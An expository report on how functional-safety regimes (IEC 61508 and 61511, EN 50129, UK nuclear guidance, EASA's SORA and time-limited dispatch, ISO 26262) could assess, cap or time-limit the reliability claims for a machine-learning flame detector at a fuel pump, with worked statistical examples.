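Braband and Schäbe count a trained model's errors among the random failures that a SIL permits, and they show how to divide that allowance between the hardware and the AI. For a SIL 1 function with a PFD limit of 0.1, they give 0.05 to each. They illustrate how to use the AI's share with a deliberately simple classifier that sorts objects into "left" and "right" by a single measured value. The values in each group follow a normal distribution, and the classifier answers "left" below a threshold and "right" above it.

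The dangerous error is to call a left object "right". Its probability, α, would be easy to calculate if the mean and spread of the left group were known, but the system has to learn both from examples. Braband and Schäbe therefore replace the learned values with pessimistic limits, each of which has a chance γ of being wrong. The AI's share has to cover all of this:

0.05 = α + 2γ, for instance with α = 0.025 and γ = 0.0125

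For the flame detector, suppose the left group is fires, with measured values that average 0 and have a spread of 1. If these figures were exact, a threshold of 1.96 would miss 2.5% of fires. If they come from only 30 example fires, the pessimistic mean is about 0.43 and the pessimistic spread about 1.41, so the threshold must rise to about 3.2. With 1,000 examples, it is about 2.1. At a higher threshold, the detector mistakes more welders' torches and low suns for fires, so a shortage of example fires leads to more needless shutdowns.

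A model's errors are systematic, but Schäbe and Braband's 2015 paper gives a reason to budget for them as for random breakdowns. A fault in a program causes a failure only when some input triggers it. If the inputs arrive at random, the faults are rare and independent of each other, and conditions stay the same, the failures occur over time just as random breakdowns do. Their example is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. One of its faults showed only when an operator typed an unusual sequence of keys within eight seconds, so the failures looked random from outside.

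This answer justifies adding the model's miss rate to those of the controller and the valve, although the misses will still cluster at plants with an unusual fuel. The budget also depends on a trustworthy miss rate. Braband and Schäbe can calculate theirs only because they assume they know the true shape of the two distributions, which is why they call the example academic. They pose an open research problem about which assumptions would allow a safety case for a classifier when the true model is unknown, and their classifier sorts points in two dimensions, whereas an image has millions.

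### Counting what the assessor already believes

The test formula ignores the detector's inner workings and how its makers developed it. Bayesian inference can include knowledge of the development. The assessor starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible miss rates, and updates it with each test result. But she cannot learn from development records how likely a miss rate of 0.0013 is compared with 0.0014, and if she picks a curve for the prior because it is convenient, the answer may depend on that choice.

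Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this. The assessor commits only to statements she can defend, and the least favourable prior consistent with them is then calculated. According to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), this prior gives the lowest confidence of any that fit those statements.

Suppose the assessor is 90% sure, from the training records and earlier tests, that the camera misses no more than one fire in 1,000. She has no view about the other 10%. The least favourable case puts the whole 90% at exactly one in 1,000, and the whole 10% just above the pump's limit of one in 200, where a bad detector is hardest to expose. After n fires without a miss, her confidence that the detector meets the limit is at least

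0.9 × 0.999ⁿ / (0.9 × 0.999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.995ⁿ)

This reaches 95% after 187 fires, compared with 598 in the plain test. If she had been only 50% sure at the start, she would need 734. Partial evidence can therefore reduce the number of fires needed, but weak prior evidence does not. The 95% is also a stronger claim than in the plain test, because it is about this detector.

The reduction is similar on a larger scale. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, compare the two calculations for self-driving cars that should cause no more deaths per mile than average US drivers. The plain calculation requires 275 million miles without a death. With 90% prior confidence that the cars are a hundred times safer than required, the figure falls to 69 million.

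The result then depends on whether the 90% is justified. In an example from Strigini (2025), someone is 90% sure that the probability of a mishap is 10⁻⁷ per mission but allows a 10% chance that it is 10⁻². The expected probability is about 10⁻³, which is 10,000 times higher than the claimed figure. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as cases in which costly assessments before operation turned out to be badly wrong.

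In the worked case, one missed fire cuts the guaranteed confidence to zero, and no later run of successes restores it. The assessor said only that she was 90% confident the miss rate was at most one in 1,000. All of that confidence may have rested on a belief that the camera never misses, which the miss has refuted. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, a 2025 study, finds the same for some priors, where even an infinite failure-free record after a failure would not be enough. The assessor can avoid this by stating more at the start, for instance how likely she thinks a small but nonzero miss rate is, but she then has to defend that statement too.

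### Confidence for the next few fires

A SIL claim covers every future demand, but an owner deciding about next year needs a more modest claim. Bishop and colleagues calculate a "confidence horizon", the amount of further operation that a failure-free record supports at a chosen confidence. For a 95% chance of no mishap, the horizon depends strongly on the prior probability that the system has no dangerous design fault.

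| Prior probability of no dangerous fault | Further operation supported, as a multiple of past operation |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 |
| 0.92 | 5 |
| 0.82 | 1 |
| 0.50 | 0.2 |
| 0.07 | 0.04 |

If the camera is installed at 100 pumps and each pump has a fire every 20 years, the supplier sees five fires a year. After two years the cameras have caught all ten fires. With a prior probability of 0.92, this record supports another 50 fires, or ten years of operation at those pumps. With a prior of 0.50, it supports only two more fires, or about five months. Because the horizon is an amount of operation, expanding to 1,000 pumps would use up the 50 fires within a year.

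A fleet that grows at a steady rate will accumulate another five times its past operation in only about 1.45 times the calendar time that has already passed. Bishop and colleagues give the example of a pilot with five vehicles over 24 months, followed by ten new vehicles a month. When the expansion starts, the horizon drops to ten months. If the maker adds only three vehicles a month for the first year, the horizon never drops below 15.4 months. These figures support small first deployments, because slow growth lets the maker gather evidence before the risk increases.

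The argument fits the flame detector less well than the example suggests. Nobody can credibly give an image model a 92% chance of having no dangerous fault, and Bishop and colleagues do not expect such confidence for complex systems that depend on machine learning. They suggest a very low miss rate as a substitute, as long as it adds negligible risk over the period. A camera that misses one fire in 1,000 has a 5% chance of missing at least one of the next 50, which uses up the entire allowance. Over the next five fires the chance is 0.5%, which is tolerable. The method can therefore justify using the camera on a few pumps for a limited time, with further tests alongside, but it does not establish a SIL. A single missed fire would end that permission, because the calculation would then leave no confidence at all.

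### Estimating the miss rate of a learned model

Test fires show whether the detector failed but not how close it came to failing. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) try to get more information from each picture. They consider small regions of possible inputs where the right answer should not change, such as versions of one flame picture that differ slightly in brightness or position. For each region, they estimate the share of variants that the model gets wrong. They weight each share by how often inputs from that region occur in service, then add the results to estimate the probability that the model misclassifies a random input.

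Suppose 2% of the variants around pictures of small, pale flames fool the camera, and such pictures will make up 5% of the fire pictures it takes. They contribute 0.001 to the total. Many earlier methods tested only whether any variant could fool the model, and one nearly always can. Dong and colleagues consider it neither necessary nor realistic to require that none can, and prefer to compare a proportion with an acceptable risk. They tried their approach on simulated underwater vehicles and a physical ground vehicle.

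The result is a probability per picture, which for the flame detector must still be converted into a figure for missed fires. The weights are the weaker part, because they depend on knowing how often pale flames, steam and low sun will occur together. An error in the weights affects the final figure, however carefully the developers examined each region.

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, April 2026) proposes a certificate for AI in general, modelled on aviation. In the first stage, a public authority sets the acceptable probability of failure and the range of disturbances that the system must withstand. In the second, the developer samples the model's behaviour, which requires no access to its internals, and calculates an upper bound on its failure rate. The model passes only if this bound does not exceed the acceptable probability.

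The sampling starts from a picture that the model classifies correctly. A program makes many disturbed copies and records the model's highest confidence in a wrong answer for each. If these scores follow a normal distribution, or can be transformed into one, the program calculates the probability that a disturbance will cause an error. It averages this probability over many pictures of the same category and adds a safety margin from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sample average can lie from the true one. In tests on aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons, the estimates differed from the exact results by less than 1% and took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours.

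Levy and Perl's case study is an emergency braking system with a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. They divide the risk among glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise, weighted by how often each occurs. They do not report a measured failure rate for any real system, and the limit would be hard to verify because of the number of samples needed. For a margin t and a permitted error α, Hoeffding's inequality requires ln(1/α) / (2t²) samples. At 99% confidence and a margin of 10⁻⁹, that is 2.3 × 10¹⁸ pictures, which would take about 73,000 years at a million pictures a second. The pump's limit of 0.005 at 95% confidence requires about 60,000 pictures, which is feasible but a hundred times the plain test's 598 demands. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the bound is very conservative and could lead developers to abandon models that are safe enough.

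The choice of pictures is a bigger problem for the flame detector. The sampling uses only pictures that the model already classifies correctly, so a clean-burning gas flame that it never recognises would be left out of the calculation. The certificate would show how stable the camera's correct detections are but not how many fires it misses, so it could only supplement a test with real fires.

### Which levels testing alone can reach

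In rare use, at ten test fires a day, demonstrating SIL 1 takes three days and the pump's own limit about two months. Test fires alone can therefore plausibly support a numerical claim for SIL 1 or SIL 2. SIL 3 would take most of a year of varied, independent fires with no misses. SIL 4 would take eight years, during which nobody could improve the model. In continuous use, 100 identical machines need four months to demonstrate the lenient SIL 1 figure and more than three years for SIL 2. At the strict end of its band, each level takes ten times as long.

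Ladkin and Littlewood are more pessimistic and see significant obstacles to relying on testing alone at SIL 2 and above. In a 2013 mailing-list post titled *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*, a member of the German discussions on IEC 61508 reported that most people thought it implausible for companies to have enough good data even for SIL 2. Both judgements concern conventional software, mostly assessed on records of past use, and the quality of those records is often a bigger problem than their length. An assessor who uses staged fires has more control over both quality and length, but above SIL 2 she has to rely on prior evidence about the model or on other parts of the safety function.

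### After a move or a retraining

Evidence applies only to one version of the detector in one set of conditions. Schäbe and Braband give the example of guidance software written for the Ariane 4 rocket and reused in Ariane 5, which had a greater horizontal acceleration. Ariane 5's first flight failed in 1996 because a number became too large for the program to handle. Even a flawless record on Ariane 4 would have been worthless as evidence for Ariane 5.

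Discarding all old evidence after every change is also wasteful if there is good reason to think the new conditions are no harder. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, use conservative Bayesian inference for a self-driving car that has driven through a winter and now faces summer. They assume 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous, because the share of difficult situations falls from 14% in winter to 9% in summer. After 200 failure-free summer situations, the confidence that the car fails in no more than one situation in 1,000 is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter situations raises it to 89.9%, about as much as 120 more summer situations would. Winter driving beyond that adds very little, because it doesn't reduce the doubt about whether summer is more dangerous.

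The flame detector could carry over some of its record in this way from a plant with steam in 10% of fires to one with steam in 2%. If it moved in the opposite direction, there would be no basis for assuming that conditions at the new plant are no harder than at the old one.

Retraining is harder to handle. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues count it as a change of context, but their calculation keeps the system fixed and leaves software updates for later work. Schäbe and Braband state that a component must usually be treated as a different one after a bug fix. Bishop and colleagues would still count the old record if the developer can convincingly show that the change has not reduced safety, but they warn that repairs to a learned system may make it worse. For example, training the camera on new pictures of fires in steam could make it worse at recognising small flames in sunlight.

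Retraining and retesting until a version passes also makes the pass weaker evidence. Suppose a supplier retrains the camera after every failed test, and each version misses one fire in 20. Each version has a 5% chance of detecting all 59 fires in a new test, so the chance that at least one of 20 versions passes is 63%. An assessor who sees only the passing test would accept that version at 95% confidence, so she also needs to know how many versions failed before it.

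## How do existing regimes allow use under conditions or with a capped claim?

A pass is worth little if people use the component outside the conditions that the evidence covers. For ordinary equipment, process plants, railways and nuclear sites have long attached conditions to a pass or limited how much safety an owner may credit to a system, however well it seems to work. Drone operators can also provide less evidence if they keep their drones away from people. Unlike a trial permit, these arrangements have no end date.

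### Conditions that travel with the component

Under IEC 61508, the conditions of use go into a safety manual, which the supplier writes and the buyer must follow. The manual remains binding in the draft third edition. For software, an annex covers the manual's purpose, its contents and the justification of its claims, so a camera maker could not claim that its model works in all weather without justifying it.

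For the flame detector, the manual might limit use to one version of the model, one camera and lens, petrol and diesel fires, and distances of up to 20 metres. It might also require a lamp at the pump and monthly cleaning of the lens. The owner can check all of these conditions without knowing anything about neural networks. The supplier doesn't visit the pump, so enforcement depends largely on the owner. If the owner ignores the manual, the camera's systematic capability (SC) no longer holds, and the shutdown function loses part of the basis for its SIL, even if the camera still catches every fire.

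Railways have a more formal process for passing on conditions of use. CENELEC's *Railway Application* (2026), the draft text of the new EN 50129 for signalling electronics, has a clause on managing "safety-related application conditions" and another on how safety cases depend on one another. The supplier lists the conditions in its safety case. The company that builds the product into a larger system must meet each condition in its own design or pass it on. Any remaining conditions go to the railway duty holder, the body accountable for running the railway, which can turn them into operating rules or maintenance tasks. The owner, operator and maintainer may share this accountability, and CENELEC expects them to agree on how to divide it at the earliest stages.

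According to *Safety Management*, the rail consultancy Ricardo's explanation of the process, an independent safety assessor checks the safety case. This is almost always the same body that assesses the change under European rules on railway risk. The Irish rail regulator, CRR, lets railway companies go beyond its checklist for safety cases if their own management systems require more. If nobody meets a condition, the argument for the product has a gap, and the railway can't rely on the acceptance based on that argument.

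CENELEC also separates products from their uses. When one authority accepts a generic product, others can recognise that acceptance without further assessment, but this recognition does not extend to specific applications. EN 50129 covers only signalling, but the same division would suit the flame detector. The camera would pass once, with conditions, and each plant would then show that it meets those conditions.

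Some conditions are hard to verify, though. Suppose the supplier allows the camera only where steam surrounds the pump in no more than 2% of fires. The pump has a fire once every 20 years, so the owner will never see enough fires to know the percentage. She could instead record how many hours steam surrounds the pump, but this gives the right answer only if fires are no more likely in steam, and a burst steam pipe could cause both the steam and the fire.

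### A railway category below SIL 1

Railways also have a category for functions that matter for safety but don't need a SIL. CENELEC's draft uses "basic integrity" for safety-related functions that may fail at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour (about once in 11 years) or higher. The term also covers functions unrelated to safety, but EN 50129 sets no further requirements for those.

BSI's *Railway Application* (2026), the British edition of the finished standard, adds a column for basic integrity to the tables of techniques and a clause on the safety report for functions in that category. A developer therefore still has to give an assessor evidence for functions below the lowest SIL, whereas the car industry's QM label adds no safety requirements. If the risk analysis gives a stricter limit than 10⁻⁵, the function needs a SIL. The 2026 edition replaces the 2018 edition, which BSI will withdraw on 31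 May 2029.

Machine learning is also not marked "not recommended" in this category, so a locomotive's flame detector could enter service without a special justification, as long as the railway can tolerate that many failures.

The hourly figure can mislead when a detector is rarely needed. If a fire breaks out in the engine bay once every 20 years, even a detector that misses every fire does so only once in 175,000 hours, which is below 10⁻⁵ per hour. The risk analysis therefore has to consider the chance that the detector misses a given fire.

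### A factor of ten for ordinary control systems

Most process plants have a control system that keeps flows, temperatures and pressures where they should be. It has no SIL, but some of what it does makes the plant safer, and owners want credit for this. IEC 61511, the process industry's version of IEC 61508, lets them claim a risk reduction factor of at most 10 for a protective action by the control system, according to Ed Marszal of the consultancy Kenexis, who sits on an American committee that works on the standard and explained the clause in a podcast in January 2025. An owner who claims the full 10 has to assume that the action fails on one demand in ten, which is where SIL 1 begins.

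HSL (2016), the laboratory of Britain's safety regulator, gave the limit as "less than 10", so the wording Marszal reads out is very slightly looser. HSL also says that, for accidents the control system itself causes, the owner may not assume a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour, the same figure that marks the edge of basic integrity on railways.

The factor of 10 is a maximum. The owner can claim it only if the equipment is capable of it and she documents the protective action, tests it at suitable intervals, guards it against tampering and controls any changes to it. She must also work out how much of each accident scenario depends on the control system. She may credit the control system with one protective action if it caused the problem, or two if it did not.

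Marszal's example is a heater in which liquid flows through tubes over a gas flame. If the flow stops, the tubes can overheat and burst. A faulty flow control loop in the control system might have caused this. The same system might also carry the temperature alarm that prompts an operator to step in, and it might turn the flame down automatically. The control system would then have three roles in one scenario, so the owner can claim credit for either the alarm or the smaller flame, but not both.

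Marszal defends the limit of two protective actions by examining the parts they share. The actions should have separate sensors and separate input and output circuits, and should share only the processor. Suppose each action fails independently on 8% of demands, and the processor fails on 0.2%. Two actions then fail together on about 0.08 × 0.08 + 0.002 = 0.84% of demands, a risk reduction of 119, which justifies a claim of 100. A third action of the same quality would raise the figure to only about 400, not 1,000, because the processor alone fails on one demand in 500. A backup controller does not solve this, because it takes over only when the system detects a fault in the first controller, and the two may share firmware.

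The fuel pump needs a total risk reduction of 200. Suppose the owner runs the flame detector's model in the control system, where it stops the pump's motor, and uses a separate infrared detector to close the valve. If the camera qualifies for the full factor of 10, the infrared function only has to provide the remaining factor of 20. This is a PFD of 0.05, so the infrared function needs SIL 1 instead of SIL 2. The camera needs 29 test fires without a miss instead of several hundred.

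The cap suits an AI component because it leaves a wide margin for what the owner doesn't know. Under the cap, the owner assumes the camera misses one fire in ten. Even in steam it misses only one in 20, so the owner doesn't need to know how often there is steam. But the cap does not help at a plant whose fuel burns with a flame the camera never recognises.

Multiplying 10 by 20 also gives the wrong total if the camera and the infrared detector miss the same fires. IEC 61511 requires the owner to look for such common causes of failure. Marszal describes two flow meters that have separate connections to the same pipe but can still clog at the same time for the same reason. Steam could likewise blind both flame detectors.

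Enforcement starts with the plant's own staff. After the main risk analysis, a smaller group of control engineers commonly checks whether the credit given to each layer is justified. If the camera's credit isn't, the group has to remove it, and the infrared function needs SIL 2 again. The cap still applies if the camera only warns an operator, because HSL counts operator actions as part of the ordinary control system. It no longer applies if the owner builds the system to IEC 61511, but then the model has to meet the requirements for a safety function.

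### Nuclear limits on computer-based systems

*Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for inspectors at Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, generally limits the claim for a computer-based system to a failure probability of about 0.3 per demand. Claiming a lower probability requires a sufficiently robust justification, which is the two-part case of production excellence and independent checks. ONR chose 0.3 so that claims of around 0.1, where SIL 1 begins, would clearly need this justification.

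With current techniques, ONR considers 10⁻⁴ the lowest failure probability that anyone can justifiably claim for a single computer-based safety system. This is ten times higher than IEC's lower limit, so such a system cannot claim SIL 4. ONR would consider a lower figure if software engineering improves. When an operator needs several different systems for the most important safety functions, at least one should not be computer-based.

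| Limit | Lowest miss rate the owner may assume for the camera | Test fires without a miss, 95% confidence | PFD left for separate equipment at the pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK nuclear, without a special justification | 3 in 10 | 9 | 0.017 (SIL 1) |
| Ordinary control system, IEC 61511 | 1 in 10 | 29 | 0.05 (SIL 1) |
| UK nuclear, with the best justification | 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | No separate equipment needed |

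The last column assumes that the camera and the other equipment fail independently. The last row also assumes that the limit applies to the camera's whole shutdown function, including the valve.

ONR is stricter than IEC 61511 about combining small credits. IEC 61511 allows two protective actions in a plant's control system a combined risk reduction factor of 100. ONR warns its inspectors about operators who combine several low-integrity computer systems in this way, because it is hard to tell whether the systems' software could fail together. Their combined claim in one accident sequence should be no better than a probability of failure on demand of about 0.1 (a factor of about 10). If the operator wants to claim more, the inspector considers whether each system should go through the full two-part justification.

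These limits are guidance for inspectors, who use their judgement when they assess a plant's safety case. If an operator claims higher reliability than the limits without a good justification, inspectors are likely to challenge the claim, and the operator may have to make up the difference with other equipment.

A companion guide, ONR's *Safety Related Systems and Instrumentation* (2023), covers technology so complex or novel that nobody can predict its failures from its parts. It says that if such a system could cause an accident, the operator should assume a failure rate high enough that experience would soon show if the assumed rate was too low. For example, after two years of commissioning without a failure, the operator could assume one failure every two years. ONR accepts that this is pessimistic, but values it for "forcing the main safety dependence to be placed elsewhere".

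The guide also warns against averaging failures across a control system's actions. If a system performs 100 different actions and fails once a year, the operator may not assume that each action fails once every 100 years, because one action could cause all the failures. The operator may spread the failures evenly only when adding up the accident rate for the whole site, and only across faults with the same consequences and protection.

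Trained models need the same caution because their misses tend to cluster. If the camera misses 1% of test fires spread evenly over ten fuels, it could be missing 10% of the fires for one fuel and none for the others. The testers need 59 fires per fuel, or 590 in all, to show a miss rate of at most one in 20 for each fuel.

### Less evidence for flights over fewer people

Drone rules go further and let an operator accept restrictions in place of some assurance. The Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) is for flights that are too risky for the simplest rules but don't need the full certification required for a crewed aircraft. EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) adopts version 2.5 of the method. The method's target is fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours.

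SORA assigns a specific assurance and integrity level (SAIL), from I to VI, to the planned operation, not to the drone. The operator determines the ground risk class from the drone's size and speed and the highest population density beneath it. The air risk class, from a to d, depends on how likely the drone is to meet a crewed aircraft. The operator uses a table to find the SAIL for the two classes. The SAIL determines how robustly the operator has to meet each of 17 safety objectives, such as trained crew, good maintenance and a reliable design.

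Suppose a drone is three metres across, flies at up to 35 metres per second and stays in airspace of class b, where it will seldom meet a crewed aircraft. The operator uses no other measures to reduce the ground risk.

| Where the drone flies | Ground risk class | SAIL | Objectives at high / medium / low robustness / not required | Evidence for the design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suburb, under 5,000 people per km² | 6 | V | 15 / 2 / 0 / 0 | EASA type certificate |
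| Large plots, under 500 per km² | 5 | IV | 4 / 13 / 0 / 0 | EASA design verification report |
| Small farms, under 50 per km² | 4 | III | 1 / 9 / 6 / 1 | Designer's statement may be enough |
| Ground closed to outsiders | 1 | II | 0 / 1 / 10 / 6 | Designer's statement may be enough |

The same drone therefore needs a type certificate over a suburb but may need only its designer's statement over farmland, because a crash there is much less likely to hit anyone. But a restriction lowers the required level only if it reduces the risk that determines that level. In busier airspace of class c, the drone stays at SAIL IV even over closed ground, because closing the ground does not reduce the risk to other aircraft.

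The crew must also keep the drone within the restriction. They plan the flight within a set area surrounded by a safety margin. If the drone enters the margin, they bring it back or land it. If it reaches the outer edge, they start emergency procedures, which may mean ending the flight at once. Beyond the edge is a further strip of ground where an out-of-control drone should come down. The national authority's permission covers only flights within its stated limits.

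A lower SAIL can bring stricter requirements for containment, the measures that keep the drone inside the area. If a stadium with 50,000 people is less than a kilometre from the closed ground, a drone at SAIL V needs only low-robustness containment. At SAIL II, the operator avoids a type certificate for the whole drone, but the containment must be high-robustness and EASA has to verify it.

SORA also grades a safety measure's performance and the confidence in that performance separately, which EASA calls integrity and assurance. The lower grade sets the measure's robustness, so a measure with medium integrity and low assurance has only low robustness. EASA also gives extra guidance for SAIL II designs with novel or complex features and very little operating experience, which would probably include many AI systems.

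Fencing off the fuel pump would be the equivalent of flying over closed ground. Because people work nearby, the owner tolerates a spreading fire only once every 4,000 years. If nobody could be near the pump while it runs, she might accept one every 400 years. The shutdown function could then fail on one fire in 20 instead of one in 200, so it would need SIL 1 instead of SIL 2. If the whole allowance for failures went to the camera, it would need 59 test fires instead of 598. The model wouldn't have to recognise anything new, but someone would have to make sure the pump never runs while the gate is open.

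### Limits that someone can check

One of SORA's objectives is that the environmental conditions for safe flight are "defined and measurable". It applies even at SAIL I, where operators don't have to show compliance with nine of the other objectives. Limits on the flame detector's use are likewise useful only if they are defined and measurable.

| Limit on the flame detector | How to check it | Response to a breach |
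|---|---|---|
| Indoors only | The installer looks | No installation |
| Approved version of the model only | The controller compares a digital fingerprint at start-up | The pump does not start |
| Nobody near the pump | A switch on the gate | The pump stops |
| No steam around the pump | A humidity meter | The pump stops |
| Only scenes like the training data | No simple instrument | None, if nobody notices |

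The British safety regulator, HSE, counts everything a safety function needs in order to work as safety-related, even its utilities. That includes any instrument that enforces a limit on use. If the claim for the camera depends on the humidity meter, the owner has to test and maintain the meter and include its failures in the calculation.

A humidity meter that fails to detect steam one time in 20 is enough to make the camera usable at the plant with steam in 10% of fires. Without the meter, the camera misses 0.68% of fires there, which is above the 0.5% limit for the whole function. A stopped pump cannot feed a fire, so if the meter stops the pump in 95% of steamy periods, the camera misses about 0.23% of the remaining fires. Adding 0.1% for the controller and 0.1% for a valve that the owner tests every six months brings the total to 0.43%, which is below the limit.

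The condition "indoors only" is useful because it substitutes for a limit that nobody can measure, which is how far a scene can differ from the training data. It excludes rain, fog and most low sun, which can make a scene unlike that data, but it doesn't exclude a new lamp, a repainted wall or a different fuel. The owner can add rules for changes like these, but only for the ones somebody has thought of.

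Even a second model that detected every unfamiliar picture would fail to detect some changes. If steam becomes five times as frequent, each picture may still look like something in the training set, while the camera's overall miss rate rises. The owner can discover this only by keeping records over time.

A capped claim avoids much of this difficulty because it limits how much risk reduction the owner may credit to the camera, without restricting the conditions in which the camera is used. An owner who claims a risk reduction factor of 10 needs the camera to detect nine in ten fires at her own pump, and she can test that with the fuels she has.

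## How do existing regimes allow temporary operation before or below full assurance?

An airline may fly a jet for a few days with a broken backup system, and a test pilot may fly an uncertified prototype. Both permissions expire, unlike the conditions in a safety manual or the cap on a control system's credit. The airline's engineers know how safe the jet was when everything worked, what has broken and how much protection is left, but nobody knows yet how safe the prototype is.

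If the flame detector has passed for SIL 2 and the lamp that lights the scene burns out, the owner needs to know how long she may run the pump before someone replaces the lamp. If the assessor has lit only half of the test fires, the owner may want to use the detector before the remaining tests are done. Most proposals for early use of AI concern unfinished assessments, so the well-tried rules for broken equipment only partly support them.

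### Flying with something broken

For each type of aircraft, the manufacturer proposes a master list of items that may be out of order at take-off, and the aviation authority approves it. Each airline then writes its own minimum equipment list, which may be stricter than the master list but not looser. The usual repair deadlines are three, ten or 120 days. Many entries come with a condition, such as an extra check by a mechanic or a ban on flying in icy weather. Anything that matters for airworthiness and isn't on the list has to work. The captain can refuse an aircraft even if the list allows the flight, and an aircraft that isn't repaired by the deadline normally stays on the ground.

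Electronic engine controls have a more exact method, called time-limited dispatch, which lets an airline keep flying for a set number of hours after part of the controls' redundancy has failed. According to Prescott and Andrews, these controls replaced hydromechanical ones on airliners in the 1980s, leaving pilots without a hydromechanical backup. Makers therefore build in redundant electronics.

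EASA's *Comment Response Document (CRD) to Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 03-2005* lists what the manufacturer must show for each permitted fault. The engine must still accelerate, start and relight in flight as its certificate requires, and it must still withstand hail, birds and lightning. No further single failure in the electronics may have a hazardous effect on the engine. The average rate at which engines lose control of thrust, over all flights with and without faults, must also stay within the limit for the aircraft.

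### How long is short enough?

That last condition determines the time limit, and the same calculation works for the fuel pump. Suppose two infrared detectors watch the pump and either can close the valve. The shutdown function has a PFD of 0.003 when both work and 0.03 when one has failed, and the pump's limit is 0.005. A detector fails after 100 weeks on average, and the owner then runs the pump with the other one until a repair. Her average over the years is

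average PFD = 0.003 + share of time with a failed detector × (0.03 − 0.003)

If each repair takes eight weeks, one detector is out of order for 8 of every 108 weeks, or 7.4% of the time. The average PFD is then exactly 0.005, so eight weeks is the longest she can wait. EASA's *CS-Engines Amendment 1 Change Information* would allow only four, because it requires the calculation for an engine control to meet the limit at twice the interval the manufacturer requests. The factor of two covers uncertainty in the analysis.

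The time limit also has to count from when the fault occurs. A fault that goes unnoticed until the next inspection has been present, on average, for half the time between inspections. EASA's example figures therefore allow 250 hours of flight with a fault that the cockpit displays, or 500 hours between inspections for a fault that it doesn't display.

An average can hide a short period of very high risk. By the formula above, the owner could run the pump with no protection for about 34 hours every two years and still average 0.005. EASA prevents this with a second limit. While a fault is present, the rate at which an engine loses control of thrust may not exceed ten times the permitted average. Faults that keep the rate below 75% of this limit qualify for a longer interval, unless the control has lost most of its redundancy. For the pump, the limit would be a PFD of 0.05, which would allow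 the owner to run it with one detector but not without any.

Combinations of faults need their own limits. In an example from the University of Nottingham research poster *Time-Limited Dispatch*, each of four faults qualifies for the long interval on its own, but certain pairs ground the aircraft. SAE International's *Guidelines for Time-Limited-Dispatch (TLD) Analysis for Electronic Engine Control Systems* (2018) describes the method as applicable beyond thrust control, to thrust reversers, propeller controls and overspeed protection.

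The formula needs a PFD for the camera in its current state. An owner could use it for a camera with a burnt-out lamp if someone had measured how many fires the camera misses in the dark, but not for a camera that has completed only half its test fires, because the assessor hasn't established that camera's PFD.

### New engine controls get less time

Under the engine rules, EASA treats a new control as "entry level" and sets stricter limits on how long it may operate with a fault, whatever the calculation supports. It does so because the calculation uses failure records for electronic components and covers only random failures. Errors in design, manufacturing and maintenance are left out, and these tend to come to light only as flight hours accumulate. In EASA's worked example, the calculation justifies 150 hours with a serious fault and 1,350 with a milder one, but a new control is allowed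 only 125 and 250.

A control becomes "mature" when its rate of thrust losses is stable, meets the requirement and agrees with the analysis. For large airliners, EASA expects that this might take 250,000 engine hours. The manufacturer must have a way to monitor the rate in service, and it can use the data to apply for longer intervals, which only EASA can approve.

EASA had proposed 1,000,000 hours but adopted 250,000 after Rolls-Royce objected that the original American policy specified the lower figure. The shorter period makes an excessive failure rate harder to detect. If the permitted rate is ten losses of thrust control per million hours and a control has twice that rate, it still has a 12% chance of two or fewer losses in 250,000 hours, which would look acceptable. Its chance of ten or fewer in a million hours is only 1%. Manufacturers do get more information from failures of individual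 components, which are far more frequent and which they must also compare with the analysis.

The most useful part of the engine rules for AI is the limit on how long an entry-level control may run with reduced redundancy, because it shortens the exposure to design faults that nobody has found yet. But even an entry-level control is already certified, and engineers have assessed its design and software.

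### A service record in place of a development process

ISO 26262 allows car makers to get a component accepted on its service record through a proven-in-use argument. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (Schildbach, 2018) describes this as an exceptional way to bypass the standard's whole development process. The rules are in clause 14 of part 8, which ISO last revised in the second edition (ISO, 2018) and has marked for further revision.

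Schlummer (2012), a German doctoral thesis on such arguments, gives the figures from a draft of the first edition. The manufacturer counts incidents caused by the component that could have violated a safety goal, even if they did not. It needs 70% confidence that their rate is below the limit for the component's ASIL. The last column of the table assumes 100,000 cars that each drive 300 hours a year.

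| Level | Highest incident rate per hour | Hours without an incident | Hours at the interim limit | Time for the full record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASIL A | 10⁻⁷ | 12 million | 4 million | 1 year (the minimum) |
| ASIL B and C | 10⁻⁸ | 120 million | 40 million | 4 years |
| ASIL D | 10⁻⁹ | 1.2 billion | 400 million | 40 years |

Analog Devices calculates the same 12 million hours for a rate of 10⁻⁷ using the formula in the 2018 edition. Schildbach lists limits ten times looser for ASIL A and B, so a developer should check the clause before relying on either set of limits.

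The interim limit is the closest thing in the standard to a provisional grade. If no incident has occurred yet, the manufacturer may temporarily use an incident rate three times as high, which cuts the required hours to a third. Schlummer notes that the standard gives no reason for the factor of three. The interim limit relaxes the requirement when there is the least operating data. After one incident, the relaxation no longer applies, and the full requirement for ASIL A rises to 24 million hours.

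Other industries require much shorter records. Schlummer cites four IEC 61508 criteria for field experience: an unchanged specification, ten systems in different applications, 100,000 hours and at least a year. German nuclear rules require ten units in service for two years and 10 million hours in total. The railway standard EN 50129 recommends a million hours and two years for SIL 3 and 4, "without any further explanation" according to Schäbe and Braband. At 95% confidence, a million hours without a failure supports a failure rate below about 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is in the SIL 1 range. Meeting these minimums can therefore only supplement other evidence.

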